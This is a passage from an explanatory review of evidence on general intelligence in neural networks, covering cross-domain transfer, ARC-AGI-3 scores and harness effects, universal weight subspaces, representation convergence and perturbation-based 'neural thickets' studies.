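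Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the difference. The network had already seen plenty of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost any reasoning task brought out what it had learned. It had seen far fewer logic puzzles, so it had to be trained on them directly. Three of the domains gain a good deal from training on one another, while the other three gain little from training on other domains, so the results match neither of Epoch AI's extremes.

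The estimates of transfer are probably a little too high. Every ten training steps, the researchers tested the network on 13 tasks from all the domains, and they kept the version with the best average. This favours versions that happened to do well outside the domain they were trained on.

Getting better at hard problems in one domain can also make a network worse in another. The researchers trained one copy of the smaller network on a mixture of easy and hard mathematics and another mainly on hard problems. The second copy scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics exam, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues warned about this kind of negative transfer. However, a copy trained on all six domains together generally matched or beat the specialists on their own tests. It trained on 18,000 examples and each specialist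 on only 3,000, so the comparison did not hold computation equal, but learning one domain did not seem to leave the network with much less capacity for the others.

Transfer can also run mainly in one direction. *ROSS* (2026) retrained a Qwen3.6 network with 35 billion weights on its own earlier attempts at problems from one domain. Training on mathematics raised the network's scores on every programming and instruction-following test it was given. When the network was trained on code instead, its score on the AIME mathematics competition fell by 1.8 points for the 2025 questions and rose by 1.6 for the 2026 questions. AIME has 30 questions a year, so each change is worth less than one question.

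The mathematics run in *ROSS* also complicates the contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning. Simply training the network to imitate its own correct solutions gave even higher scores on the programming and instruction-following tests. The damage that Huan and colleagues found may come from imitating another model's solutions, not from imitation itself.

*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in small networks that learned to pick the best of several candidate answers. Practice on mathematics answers improved their choice of programs, but practice on programs did little to improve their choice of mathematics answers. The paper attributes this partly to unreliable grading, since a faulty program can pass a short list of tests and the network then receives a reward for a wrong choice. One-sided transfer may therefore reflect the quality of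 the training signal more than any relation between the two skills.

### Answer format, length and existing knowledge

A network can score higher on a test by learning to format its answers correctly. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then gave it standard mathematics tests. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic where the original network already formatted its answers correctly, the score rose only from 83% to 88%. GSM8K left less room for improvement, but even as a share of the original errors, the gain was about half as large as on MATH-500. The 5-point gain on GSM8K is a better guide to what the network learned about reasoning than the 52-point gain on MATH-500.

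Format problems can hide transfer as well. Cheng and colleagues gave Zebra puzzles to three other 7-billion-weight networks, all trained mainly on mathematics or science. In these puzzles, the solver fills in a grid using clues such as who lives next to whom. All three networks scored 1% or less, while the network trained on all six domains scored 39%. The marking gives partial credit, so even a grid filled in at random should usually earn something. Scores this close to zero suggest that the three networks rarely produced a readable grid, which makes the scores a poor measure of their logical reasoning.

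Longer answers are another possible explanation. A network that learns from mathematics to write more intermediate steps may do better on many other tasks because it uses more computation on each one. Longer answers cannot explain all the transfer, though. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, answers became longer during training on mathematics and science but shorter during training on code, logic and tables. In *GlyphBench*, training on mathematics and on code both shortened answers. These lengths were measured on problems from the domain each network trained on. A direct check would give the original and retrained networks the same word limit on the transfer tests.

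Even when format and length are equal, training may only help a model use what it already knows more reliably. Cheng and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Qwen's mathematics scores rose after training that rewarded random or even wrong answers. A model can't learn mathematics from such rewards, and they raised scores much less in other model families. The 20-point rise on MATH500 after training on puzzles could have a similar cause.

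Researchers can separate reliability from new ability by allowing many attempts. If a network solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* = 0.05, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, but at least one of 64 attempts succeeds 96% of the time. Training that raises *p* to 0.5 increases the first figure to 50% and the second to almost 100%. On AIME, the original 7-billion-weight network caught up with the version trained on all six domains when each had 64 attempts per problem, so training had mostly made the network more reliable. On Zebra puzzles, the trained version stayed ahead, which suggests that it had learned something new. The trained version of the larger network stayed ahead of its original on both.

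Making a network more reliable can raise many scores at once, as the optimisation claim requires, but these gains stop once the network is reliable. If one underlying ability limits every score, training should be able to keep improving that ability after that point.

Gains across tasks are also harder to interpret when a stronger model acts as a teacher. In on-policy distillation, a student network writes answers and a teacher corrects its choice of words. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that students generally got better at mathematics even when they practised only on code or science questions. Instruction-following questions could also help. The choice of teacher affected the results more than the subject of the questions did. The mathematical ability came from the teacher, although the scores alone would look like transfer from code to mathematics.

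In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), researchers trained a network to solve mathematics problems over several turns with comments from a teacher, and then gave it programming problems. Its first answers were about as good as before the training, but it improved more after receiving comments on its programs. The network's improvement at using feedback carried over to a new subject, even though its unaided programming had not improved. This resembles the difference between learning a task and performing it. The ability that transfers may be a way of working that helps with many subjects without supplying the skill for any of them.

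### A battery of neuropsychological tests

Researchers can also give finished models tests unlike anything developers are likely to have trained them on. Epoch AI proposed using such tests to distinguish its two worlds, because the scores should correlate with the general factor only in the deep world.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) begins with a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten ordinary benchmarks. The analysis produced a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The sample was much larger than Krakauer's, but it also pooled models of different ages and sizes, which inflates such a factor.

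They then gave ten models three tests adapted from psychology. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the missing figure in a three-by-three grid. In a test of spatial working memory, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without returning to boxes already ruled out. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. The researchers wrote text and image versions of each test.

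The models' average score across the battery correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. This favours a broad ability, but with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. The individual tests were less consistent. The image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, across the six models with scores on both tests.

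The correlation of 0.09 is only weak evidence of a separate visual ability. With ten models, the confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning for two models on Raven's matrices, because those models used up their output limits before answering. This makes the scores less comparable and could weaken the correlation.

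Part of the models' difficulty was reading the images. On one image version of the token search, GPT-5 scored 63%, and adding a written description of the same information raised this to 99%. People instead lost track of which boxes they had opened, and did almost perfectly once they could see a record of their moves. The models always had a record of their own moves and still made mistakes. For eight of the ten models, the versions they found hard were not the ones people found hard. A general factor among models need not be the same ability as the general factor among people.

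### Scores on ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of performance on unfamiliar problems is the ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet began and the ARC Prize Foundation runs. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes the third version as a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and then plan. People can solve all of the games.

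The score depends on how efficiently a system plays, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. On each level, it is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 100 actions, a system that finishes in 500 scores 4%, and one that finishes in 125 scores 64%. A system could therefore go from a very low score to a fairly high one by becoming four times as efficient, without solving any new levels.

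When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder. In the July newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. On 3 September, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

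The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Earlier models' scores come from the Standard harness, so the comparison with them has to use 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

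Memory between moves has a large effect on scores. According to TNW, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar effect. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol's low score had puzzled it, since it credits the model with solving a longstanding problem in mathematics. With retained reasoning and condensed histories, Sol scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI calls the gain a tripling, but 38.3% is about five times 7.8%, so the two scores may refer to different sets of games. Either way, a model's low score on an unusual test can come from the harness rather than the model's weights.

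Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but rejects software built for the benchmark. The difference matters for generality because the people who write such software can supply much of the ability themselves, as they did in tests with Duke University. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written a special harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

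At the end of October, EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting the same two scores for Astra. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cover office work, law, coding and everyday tasks, but not ARC-AGI-3.

### General ability or targeted training

A rise from 0.37% to 62.7% in six months could mean that a general ability reached the level these games require, or that developers trained their models on similar games. The speed of the rise is not enough to distinguish these explanations, especially because the score is squared.

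The way Astra plays unfamiliar games is some evidence for a general ability. According to ARC Prize, it turned them into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the rules. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models, calls the system impressive. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust this capability is, and he expects the system to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

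The foundation withholds the games it uses for official scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its competition report, explains that the earlier benchmarks also used hidden puzzles to reduce the risk of leaks and overfitting. This makes it hard for developers to train on the exact questions, but they can still invent thousands of similar games and train on those.

The best evidence of targeted training concerns Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The article also reports results from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before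 its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though his benchmark cannot show what data Anthropic used. A single game is also weak evidence of a decline. The smaller overall gain is more informative, but it still needs careful interpretation because points on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

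The two explanations are also compatible. Practice on thousands of invented games might teach a model to explore and test its guesses, which could help it with problems that are not games. *GlyphBench* tests for this by training a network on games and then measuring its performance on other kinds of reasoning. Targeted training has produced something fairly general if the gains reach distant tasks, but not if they stop at games with familiar rules.

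Outsiders could learn more by writing private tests after a model's training has ended. The tests would require the same exploration and planning as ARC-AGI-3 but look nothing like it. For example, the model might have to learn by trial and error how an imaginary company's accounts work. A general ability should raise scores on these tests too. If scores rose only on grid-based puzzle games, that would be evidence of targeted training.

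A developer could run a more decisive experiment by training two copies of a model using the same amount of computation, removing all interactive puzzles from one copy's training, and testing both on ARC-AGI-3. If the copy trained without puzzles did nearly as well, the ability must have come from other kinds of training. If its score fell back towards 1%, the puzzles were responsible. The experiment would require access to the full training data, and Anthropic has not explained how Opus 5 made its gain.

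## Whether networks trained on different tasks share a region of parameter space

Researchers can also look for general intelligence in a network's weights. If training on very different tasks consistently moved networks to the same region of parameter space, people might reasonably call it the generally intelligent region. But weights are harder to compare than scores, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

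### One function at many points

Suppose a network has one input *x*, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies *x* by its incoming weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then multiplies what each unit passes on by that unit's outgoing weight and adds the two products. If the incoming weights are 2 and −1 and the outgoing weights are 3 and 5, the network is the point (2, −1, 3, 5) in parameter space. When *x* is 1, the first unit passes on 2 and the second passes on 0, so the output is 6. When *x* is −1, the output is 5.

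Swapping the two units, along with their connections, changes the network's parameters to (−1, 2, 5, 3). The outputs are still 6 and 5, and the output for every other *x* is also unchanged, because the order of the two products doesn't affect their sum. But the network halfway between the two, (0.5, 0.5, 4, 4), outputs 4 and 0. Averaging the parameters of two networks that behave identically can therefore produce a network that behaves quite differently.

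A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million possible orders, and a layer of 1,000 units has more than 10^2500. For units of this type, doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing weight also gives another point in parameter space with the same outputs.

*Position* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) recommends treating all the points in parameter space that compute the same function as a single object. It describes a 2022 conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that if two networks are trained separately on the same task and their units are then matched up, the networks on the straight line between them should all perform about as well. A 2023 method called Git Re-Basin found such lines after reordering units. This suggests that much of the apparent distance between trained networks comes from the order of their units, but it doesn't show that networks trained on different tasks end up close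 together.

If one point in parameter space is generally intelligent, so is every point produced by reordering that network's units. These points are widely scattered, so the generally intelligent region can't be one compact patch. The phrase could still mean the set of all points that compute suitable functions, wherever they are, or a region around one starting network with a fixed architecture, where small changes don't reorder the units. Gan and Isola explore the second kind of region by making random changes to a trained network.

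### Small moves from a pretrained network

In 2020, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues asked how many numbers training has to adjust to adapt a pretrained network to a new task. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights, and write the adapted weights as

θ = θ₀ + *Pz*,

where *z* is a short list of adjustable numbers and *P* is a fixed random matrix that turns them into a change in all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the shortest length of *z* that gives 90% of the performance of training every weight. For RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, about 200 numbers were enough for a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

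Since *P* was random, the 200 directions had no special connection with language. The result suggests that good solutions are plentiful around a pretrained network, not that every task needs the same few directions. LoRA, a method from 2021, made the idea practical. It freezes the pretrained weights and learns a change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. Wang and colleagues list further evidence that training mostly uses a small number of dimensions, but they cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues that questions whether a single dominant subspace exists.

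In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues found that they could combine skills by adding changes in weights. They fine-tuned copies of a network with weights θ₀ on different tasks, then subtracted θ₀ from each copy's weights to get a difference, τ. A network with weights θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂), where λ is a scaling factor, could often do both tasks without further training. Subtracting a task's τ from θ₀ instead made the network worse at that task. The method relies on a common starting point, because otherwise the first unit in one network would have no particular relation to the first unit in another.

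*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of this method. Eight copies of an image network were each adapted with LoRA to a different dataset, and the eight sets of weight changes were then combined in one network. That network kept an average of 64% of the adapted copies' accuracy, ranging from 98% on photographs of scenes to 41% on house numbers. Some loss is unsurprising, because a weight that has to rise by 0.3 for one task and fall by 0.3 for another ends up unchanged.

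If every difference moved the network towards the same general ability, combining them should not cause this much damage. The result fits separate skills that partly interfere with one another. But all eight tasks were image classification, and the test does not show how adding each difference on its own affected the other seven tasks.

### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

Kaushik and colleagues make the much broader claim that networks with the same architecture converge on a common subspace in each layer, whatever their task, data or starting weights. A subspace is a flat slice through a larger space, like a sheet of paper in a room. Locating a point on the sheet takes two coordinates instead of three.

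The analysis covered more than 1,200 networks and adapters, most of them from Hugging Face. About 500 were vision transformers (ViTs), which classify images. The language models included 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B and 177 versions of GPT-2. There were also 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, each trained on a different written task.

The method works on one layer at a time. The researchers collect the matching weight matrix from every network, split the matrices into rows or columns, and subtract an average. They then calculate the principal components of all the rows or columns together and keep the first few as the shared directions. To rebuild a network, they use only its coordinates along these directions.

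A typical matrix in these ViTs has 768 rows of 768 weights, so 500 networks supply 384,000 rows. If the method keeps 16 directions, it describes each row with 16 numbers. In the simplest version, a network then needs 12,288 numbers for that matrix instead of 589,824.

Kaushik and colleagues report that 16 directions hold most of the variance in the ViTs and the Mistral adapters. For LLaMA3, they observe that most directions each hold less than 0.1% of the variance. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because even if the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 directions (the width of LLaMA3-8B), each would hold only 0.024%. The first few directions hold far more than the others, which is better evidence.

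Variance is also a poor guide to performance, since a small change in weights can greatly affect how well a network does a particular task. The researchers therefore tested rebuilt networks. The table shows results for networks they left out when calculating the shared directions.

| Networks | Measure | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViTs, 16 directions | Accuracy | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Mistral adapters, directions from 450 others | Overlap with reference answers | 73.7 | 72.3 |
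| ResNet-50 image networks, 80% of variance | Accuracy | 81.0% | 77.9% |

Accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 94.1% when ViTs used to calculate the shared subspace were rebuilt from it. The subspace excludes the first and last layers, because those depend on the input format and the list of possible answers. The paper does not report scores for rebuilt LLaMA3 networks.

They also trained ViTs on new tasks by adjusting only 10,000 coordinates instead of all 86 million weights. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this gave 96.7% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for full training. On a collection of flowers, it gave 90.1% compared with 98.8%, or about eight times as many errors. They had calculated the directions for these coordinates from only four or five networks, and using more networks might have narrowed the gap.

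Wang and colleagues call the evidence for universal subspaces still preliminary. They also write that it extends across architectures, but Kaushik and colleagues compared networks only with others of the same architecture, because they know of no method for comparing subspaces between architectures.

### Other explanations for a shared subspace

A shared subspace could have causes unrelated to general intelligence, and each needs its own control.

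| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it | Did Kaushik and colleagues run it? |
|---|---|---|
| A common starting network | Networks trained from independent random weights | Yes, in smaller groups such as nine ResNet-50s, but not for the 500 ViTs or 50 LLaMA3 models |
| The architecture or the training method | Networks with random weights, or trained on random labels | No |
| Simple features common to the data | Independently trained networks with unrelated data, such as photographs and sound | Partly: the nine ResNet-50s learned from very different datasets, but all of them contained images |

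The first explanation is a serious problem for the largest experiments. Kaushik and colleagues list the ViTs as fine-tuned versions of one pretrained network, and the LLaMA3 models are fine-tuned too. Some of the ViTs look like repeated runs of one experiment, because their names differ only in a training setting. More than half of the listed GPT-2 models come from a single Hugging Face account.

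Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by 10% of its overall size, in directions unrelated to the original weights. The pretrained matrix then accounts for 1/(1 + 0.1²), or about 99%, of the sum of squared weights in each fine-tuned copy. The method subtracts only a single row or column of averages, so nearly all of the pretrained matrix remains in each of the 500 copies. Its main directions will dominate the result even if the 500 tasks have nothing in common.

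The Mistral adapters avoid part of this problem because they contain only the changes to the pretrained network, but they were all trained from the same network. Each *A* matrix has 16 rows, which LoRA normally starts at random values. If all 500 training runs used the same random values, the rows would begin in the same 16 directions, and training might not move them far. This could not explain shared directions in *B*, which normally starts at zero. Repeating the analysis on adapters trained from different random values would show how much of the sharing in *A* comes from the starting values.

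The nine ResNet-50s are better evidence because each started from its own random weights. Their training sets included images of faces, wild species, scenes, medical scans and house numbers. When the researchers calculated the directions from eight of the networks and used them to rebuild the ninth, the ninth kept most of its accuracy.

The structure these networks share is very simple, though. A ResNet processes an image with small grids of weights, often three by three, that slide across it. The researchers treated each grid as a list of nine numbers and looked for common directions among those lists, so the space had only nine dimensions. The directions could correspond to elementary patterns such as a blur or an edge. A layer that connects 512 channels to 512 others has 262,144 grids, and each has its own coordinates along these directions. Two networks could therefore build all their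 grids from the same few patterns but combine those patterns in completely different ways.

The researchers also trained 20 networks from independent random weights, each to generate one 3D shape. These networks have ordinary weight matrices, so the shared directions could capture more than small image patterns. Rebuilding the networks from those directions raised the average error against the true shape from 0.051 to 0.087. The errors varied widely, so a few bad reconstructions may account for much of the increase. This is a weaker test than the one with the ResNets because each network had contributed to the directions used to rebuild it.

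No experiment used random weights or random labels as a control. Random weights would be an easy control to beat, because their variance spreads almost evenly over all directions. Networks trained on random labels would be a more informative control. They go through the same training process but learn nothing that could help with another task, so a shared subspace among them would suggest that the architecture or the training method causes the sharing.

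When Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt the Mistral adapters using only the directions left after removing the shared ones, performance fell sharply. This confirms that the shared directions matter to the adapters but does not show why they are shared, since 500 near-copies of one network would also depend on the directions they had in common.

### Many abilities in one subspace

Even if a shared subspace remained after every control, it could contain many separate abilities. In a two-dimensional subspace, for example, a network at (1, 0) might do only arithmetic, while another at (0, 1) does only translation. Moving a network towards one skill would not give it the other.

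Kaushik and colleagues calculated 16 shared directions from LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text. Each adapter teaches the model one visual style, such as needlepoint, cave painting or Studio Ghibli animation. Images from adapters rebuilt using these directions matched their text descriptions about as well as images from the originals, with an average score of 19.8 compared with 19.7. The adapters share a subspace but still produce different styles because each has different coordinates within it.

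The number of adapters needed to find the Mistral subspace also suggests that tasks differ somewhat in the directions they use. On nine unseen tasks, the original adapters scored 73.7. When rebuilt from directions based on 50 other adapters, they scored 55.8, which rose to 66.1 with 150 and 71.9 with 250. Fifty adapters supply 800 rows of *A* for each matrix, which should be plenty to identify 16 directions if every task used the same ones. The new tasks may have needed directions that the first 50 adapters did not use much, although part of the improvement could also come from a less noisy estimate of the directions.

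The paper's main theorem concerns this kind of noise. Under its assumptions, the error from having a limited number of tasks, *T*, shrinks as 1/√*T*, so four times as many tasks would halve it. Kaushik and colleagues state that the theorem shows only how well one could estimate a small shared subspace, not that one exists.

To connect the subspace with the optimisation claim, researchers would have to find a direction in the subspace that raises scores on nearly all tasks. Kaushik and colleagues instead rebuilt each network from its own coordinates in the subspace and measured how much of its existing ability it kept. Their results are useful for storing many networks in less space, but they are compatible with both of Epoch AI's worlds.

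### Whether internal representations converge

Researchers can avoid the problem of reordered units by comparing how networks represent the same inputs. A layer represents each input as a list of numbers. Swapping two units reorders every list in the same way, so the distances between the lists stay the same. Comparing these distances also works for networks with different architectures.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of large networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Their most striking evidence came from comparing language models with vision models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) recounts that the representations of more capable language models were more similar to those of larger vision models, even though nobody had trained them to match.

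One measure of agreement between a vision model and a language model uses pictures with captions. The vision model processes each picture, and the language model processes its caption. For each pair, researchers find the *k* nearest other pictures according to the vision model and the *k* nearest other captions according to the language model, then count how many of those pictures and captions belong to the same pairs. With 1,001 pairs and *k* = 10, an average of 1% of the neighbors would match by chance if the models were unrelated, because each model selects 10 of the 1,000 other pairs.

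*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several other measures can rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Some compare the overall structure of the representations, and their chance level grows with the number of units in a layer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the best match between the larger models will usually be higher by chance alone.

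To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and repeated the whole calculation each time, including the search for the best layers. They counted only agreement above what shuffled data would usually produce. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Models still agreed significantly on which items were near one another, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. The work on weight subspaces lacks this kind of control.

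Later tests give conflicting results on whether the remaining similarity keeps growing. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement between vision and language models falls as the collection of pictures grows. In a small collection, a dog picture's nearest neighbours may be other dogs, but in a huge one, the models must also agree on breed, pose and background to match. The models agreed well on broad categories and less well on the order within each category. The paper also finds that the link with capability does not extend to recent language models, whose agreement with vision models levels off as their reasoning scores rise.

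*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the link persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. *Back into Plato's Cave* also finds that richer captions help, but only up to a point. In both papers, a vision model and a language model remain less similar than two models of the same kind. The convergence is therefore partial, and its trend depends on the test material.

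*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) adds that most of the evidence is observational. Models that agree more with each other may also do better on benchmarks because agreement and benchmark scores both increase with model size and data. The correlations between benchmark scores may have the same explanation. A controlled experiment would be to train a copy of a model to agree more with other models and measure whether its scores on unrelated tasks rise.

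Even complete agreement between networks' representations would leave most of the question unanswered. Two networks could represent exactly the same chess positions as similar, while only one could find a good move. A shared representation could make many tasks easier to learn, which would help explain transfer between them, but each task might still need its own mechanism to turn that representation into an answer.

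## What lies around a trained network's weights

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola avoided the problem of reordered units by staying close to one trained network. They added a small random number to each of its weights, tested the altered copy on a range of tasks, and repeated this hundreds of times. This is probably the most direct test in parameter space of whether any networks close to a trained one are more generally intelligent than it is.

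They used Qwen2.5 networks with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, which Alibaba had post-trained to follow instructions. They drew the random numbers from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005. Each change is tiny, but together the changes move a network with *d* weights a distance of about 0.005 × √*d*. That is about 110 for the smallest network and 890 for the largest, so the largest moved about eight times as far.

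### Solution density

Gan and Isola call the share of perturbed copies that improve on a task the solution density. For a margin *m*, it is

δ(*m*) = the probability that *s*(θ + ε) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m*,

where θ is the original network and ε is the random change to its weights. If the original scores 60% and 50 of 500 copies score 65% or more, the density for a five-point margin is 10%.

Density rose with network size for several margins. With a margin of zero, density is the share of copies that at least match the original. From the smallest network to the largest, this share rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

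If the noise left a network's ability unchanged and only altered which questions it happened to get right, about half of the copies would still match or beat the original, so the 64% share should be compared with about 50%. The rise from 0% therefore mainly shows that large networks tolerate noise that damages small ones. The density for five-point gains also rose with network size, which is better evidence that some copies improve.

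A much simpler experiment suggests why improvements might be common. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue a curve from its first few points, then tested copies with noise added to their weights on a straight line. A network trained only on straight lines was already almost perfect, and its copies all behaved much alike. When the training mixed lines, waves and other shapes, the copies continued the line in many different ways, and some were right. Noise of the same size had almost no effect on an untrained network. A broadly trained language model could similarly be balanced between many ways of answering, so that a small change to its weights makes it favour one.

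### Better at everything or better at one thing

Gan and Isola ask whether some of the copies that improve are better all-round networks than the original, or whether each improves on some tasks and gets worse on others.

To decide between them, they ranked 500 perturbed copies on each task and gave every copy a percentile. They then calculated the correlation between these percentiles for every pair of tasks. Spectral discordance is

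*D* = 1 − (the average correlation between pairs of tasks).

Three tasks, for example, form three pairs. If the pairs' correlations are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.2 and the discordance is 0.8. A discordance of 0 means all tasks rank the copies identically, and 1 means the rankings are unrelated on average. Values above 1 mean gains on one task tend to come with losses on others. With *M* tasks, the discordance cannot exceed *M*/(*M* − 1), which is about 1.17 for seven tasks.

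The seven tasks were four mathematics tests and one test each of programming, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. Discordance rose steadily with network size, and Gan and Isola describe the tasks' accuracy landscapes as largely uncorrelated. They conclude that the copies are specialists, and that those around a larger model are more specialised.

An average over all the pairs can hide a lot of structure. Six of the 21 pairs compare one mathematics test with another. If those six correlated at 0.8 and the rest at zero, the discordance would still be 0.77, even though the copies would clearly differ in a broad mathematical ability. Gan and Isola also sorted the copies into clusters with different strengths, but this is weak evidence because they chose the number of clusters, as Michaud and colleagues did with their groups of tokens.

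A discordance near 1 is also weaker evidence than the second hypothesis needs. It means that a copy's rank on one task doesn't predict its rank on another. The copy could still be at least as good as the original on both tasks, because the percentiles only compare the copies with one another. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of matching or beating the original on each of the seven tasks, independently of the others. The discordance would be 1, yet about 2.8% of the copies, or 14 out of 500, would match or beat the original on all seven.

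### What the copies do differently

Gan and Isola turned their finding into a training method, RandOpt. It tests thousands of perturbed copies of a model on 200 examples of a task, keeps the best 50, and takes a majority vote of their answers. RandOpt raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%.

Part of such gains comes only from answer formatting. On GSM8K, Gan and Isola compared the answers of a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 network with those chosen by a vote among its 50 best copies. On 19.0% of the questions, the original network had the right number in a format that the marking program rejected, and the vote corrected only the format. On another 12.3%, the original's answer was wrong and the vote's was right. Formatting accounted for about three-fifths of the improvement.

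Formatting could also raise the discordance. Three of the mathematics tests require the final answer after a row of hash signs, while Countdown and the chemistry test require it between a pair of tags. A copy that follows one of these conventions more reliably will rank higher on some tests than on others, even if all the copies have the same abilities.

The corrected answers may not reflect new ability either. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by learning one list of numbers for each layer and adding it to the layer's output, the same for every question. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as with LoRA, which changes the weight matrices. Because the addition never varies, the original network still has to do all the computation that distinguishes one question from another.

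Gröger and colleagues infer that a pretrained network already contains most of the ability it needs for these tasks, and that random noise sometimes activates it. If they are right, a specialist near the original is much the same network in a different mode. But they learned a separate list for each task, so their result does not show that a single change would improve all 17 tasks.

### How much of the difference is luck

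Dufour, Gardès and colleagues found in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) that RandOpt's gains do not depend on changing the weights. They worked mainly with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open network that scores 66.6% on Countdown by itself. A vote among its 50 best perturbed copies scored 90.8%. When they instead kept the weights unchanged and gave each copy its own fixed set of random bonuses and penalties for every token in the vocabulary, the vote scored 90.7%. Majority voting over ordinary random samples from the unchanged network did just as well, at 92.1%, although on weaker networks the choice of copies also mattered.

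Spectral discordance involves no voting, so these results don't contradict it, but a smaller finding in the same paper is more of a problem for it. On new Countdown questions, copies from the top 50 averaged 69.7%, and randomly chosen copies averaged 69.4%. The single best copy had gained 11 points on the 200 questions used to select it, but only 2.4 on the test set. Luck could explain most of the drop. If several thousand copies each had a two-thirds chance of answering any question correctly, the luckiest would score 10 or 11 points above the average on 200 questions.

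Luck of this kind pushes discordance towards 1, because random errors on different tests are unrelated. Suppose the copies' true abilities on two tests correlate at 0.8, but only a quarter of the variation in each set of scores comes from ability. The observed correlation is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Gan and Isola's formula would give a discordance of 0.8, making copies that are mostly generalists look like specialists. Scoring each copy on two separate halves of every test would show how much of the variation is repeatable.

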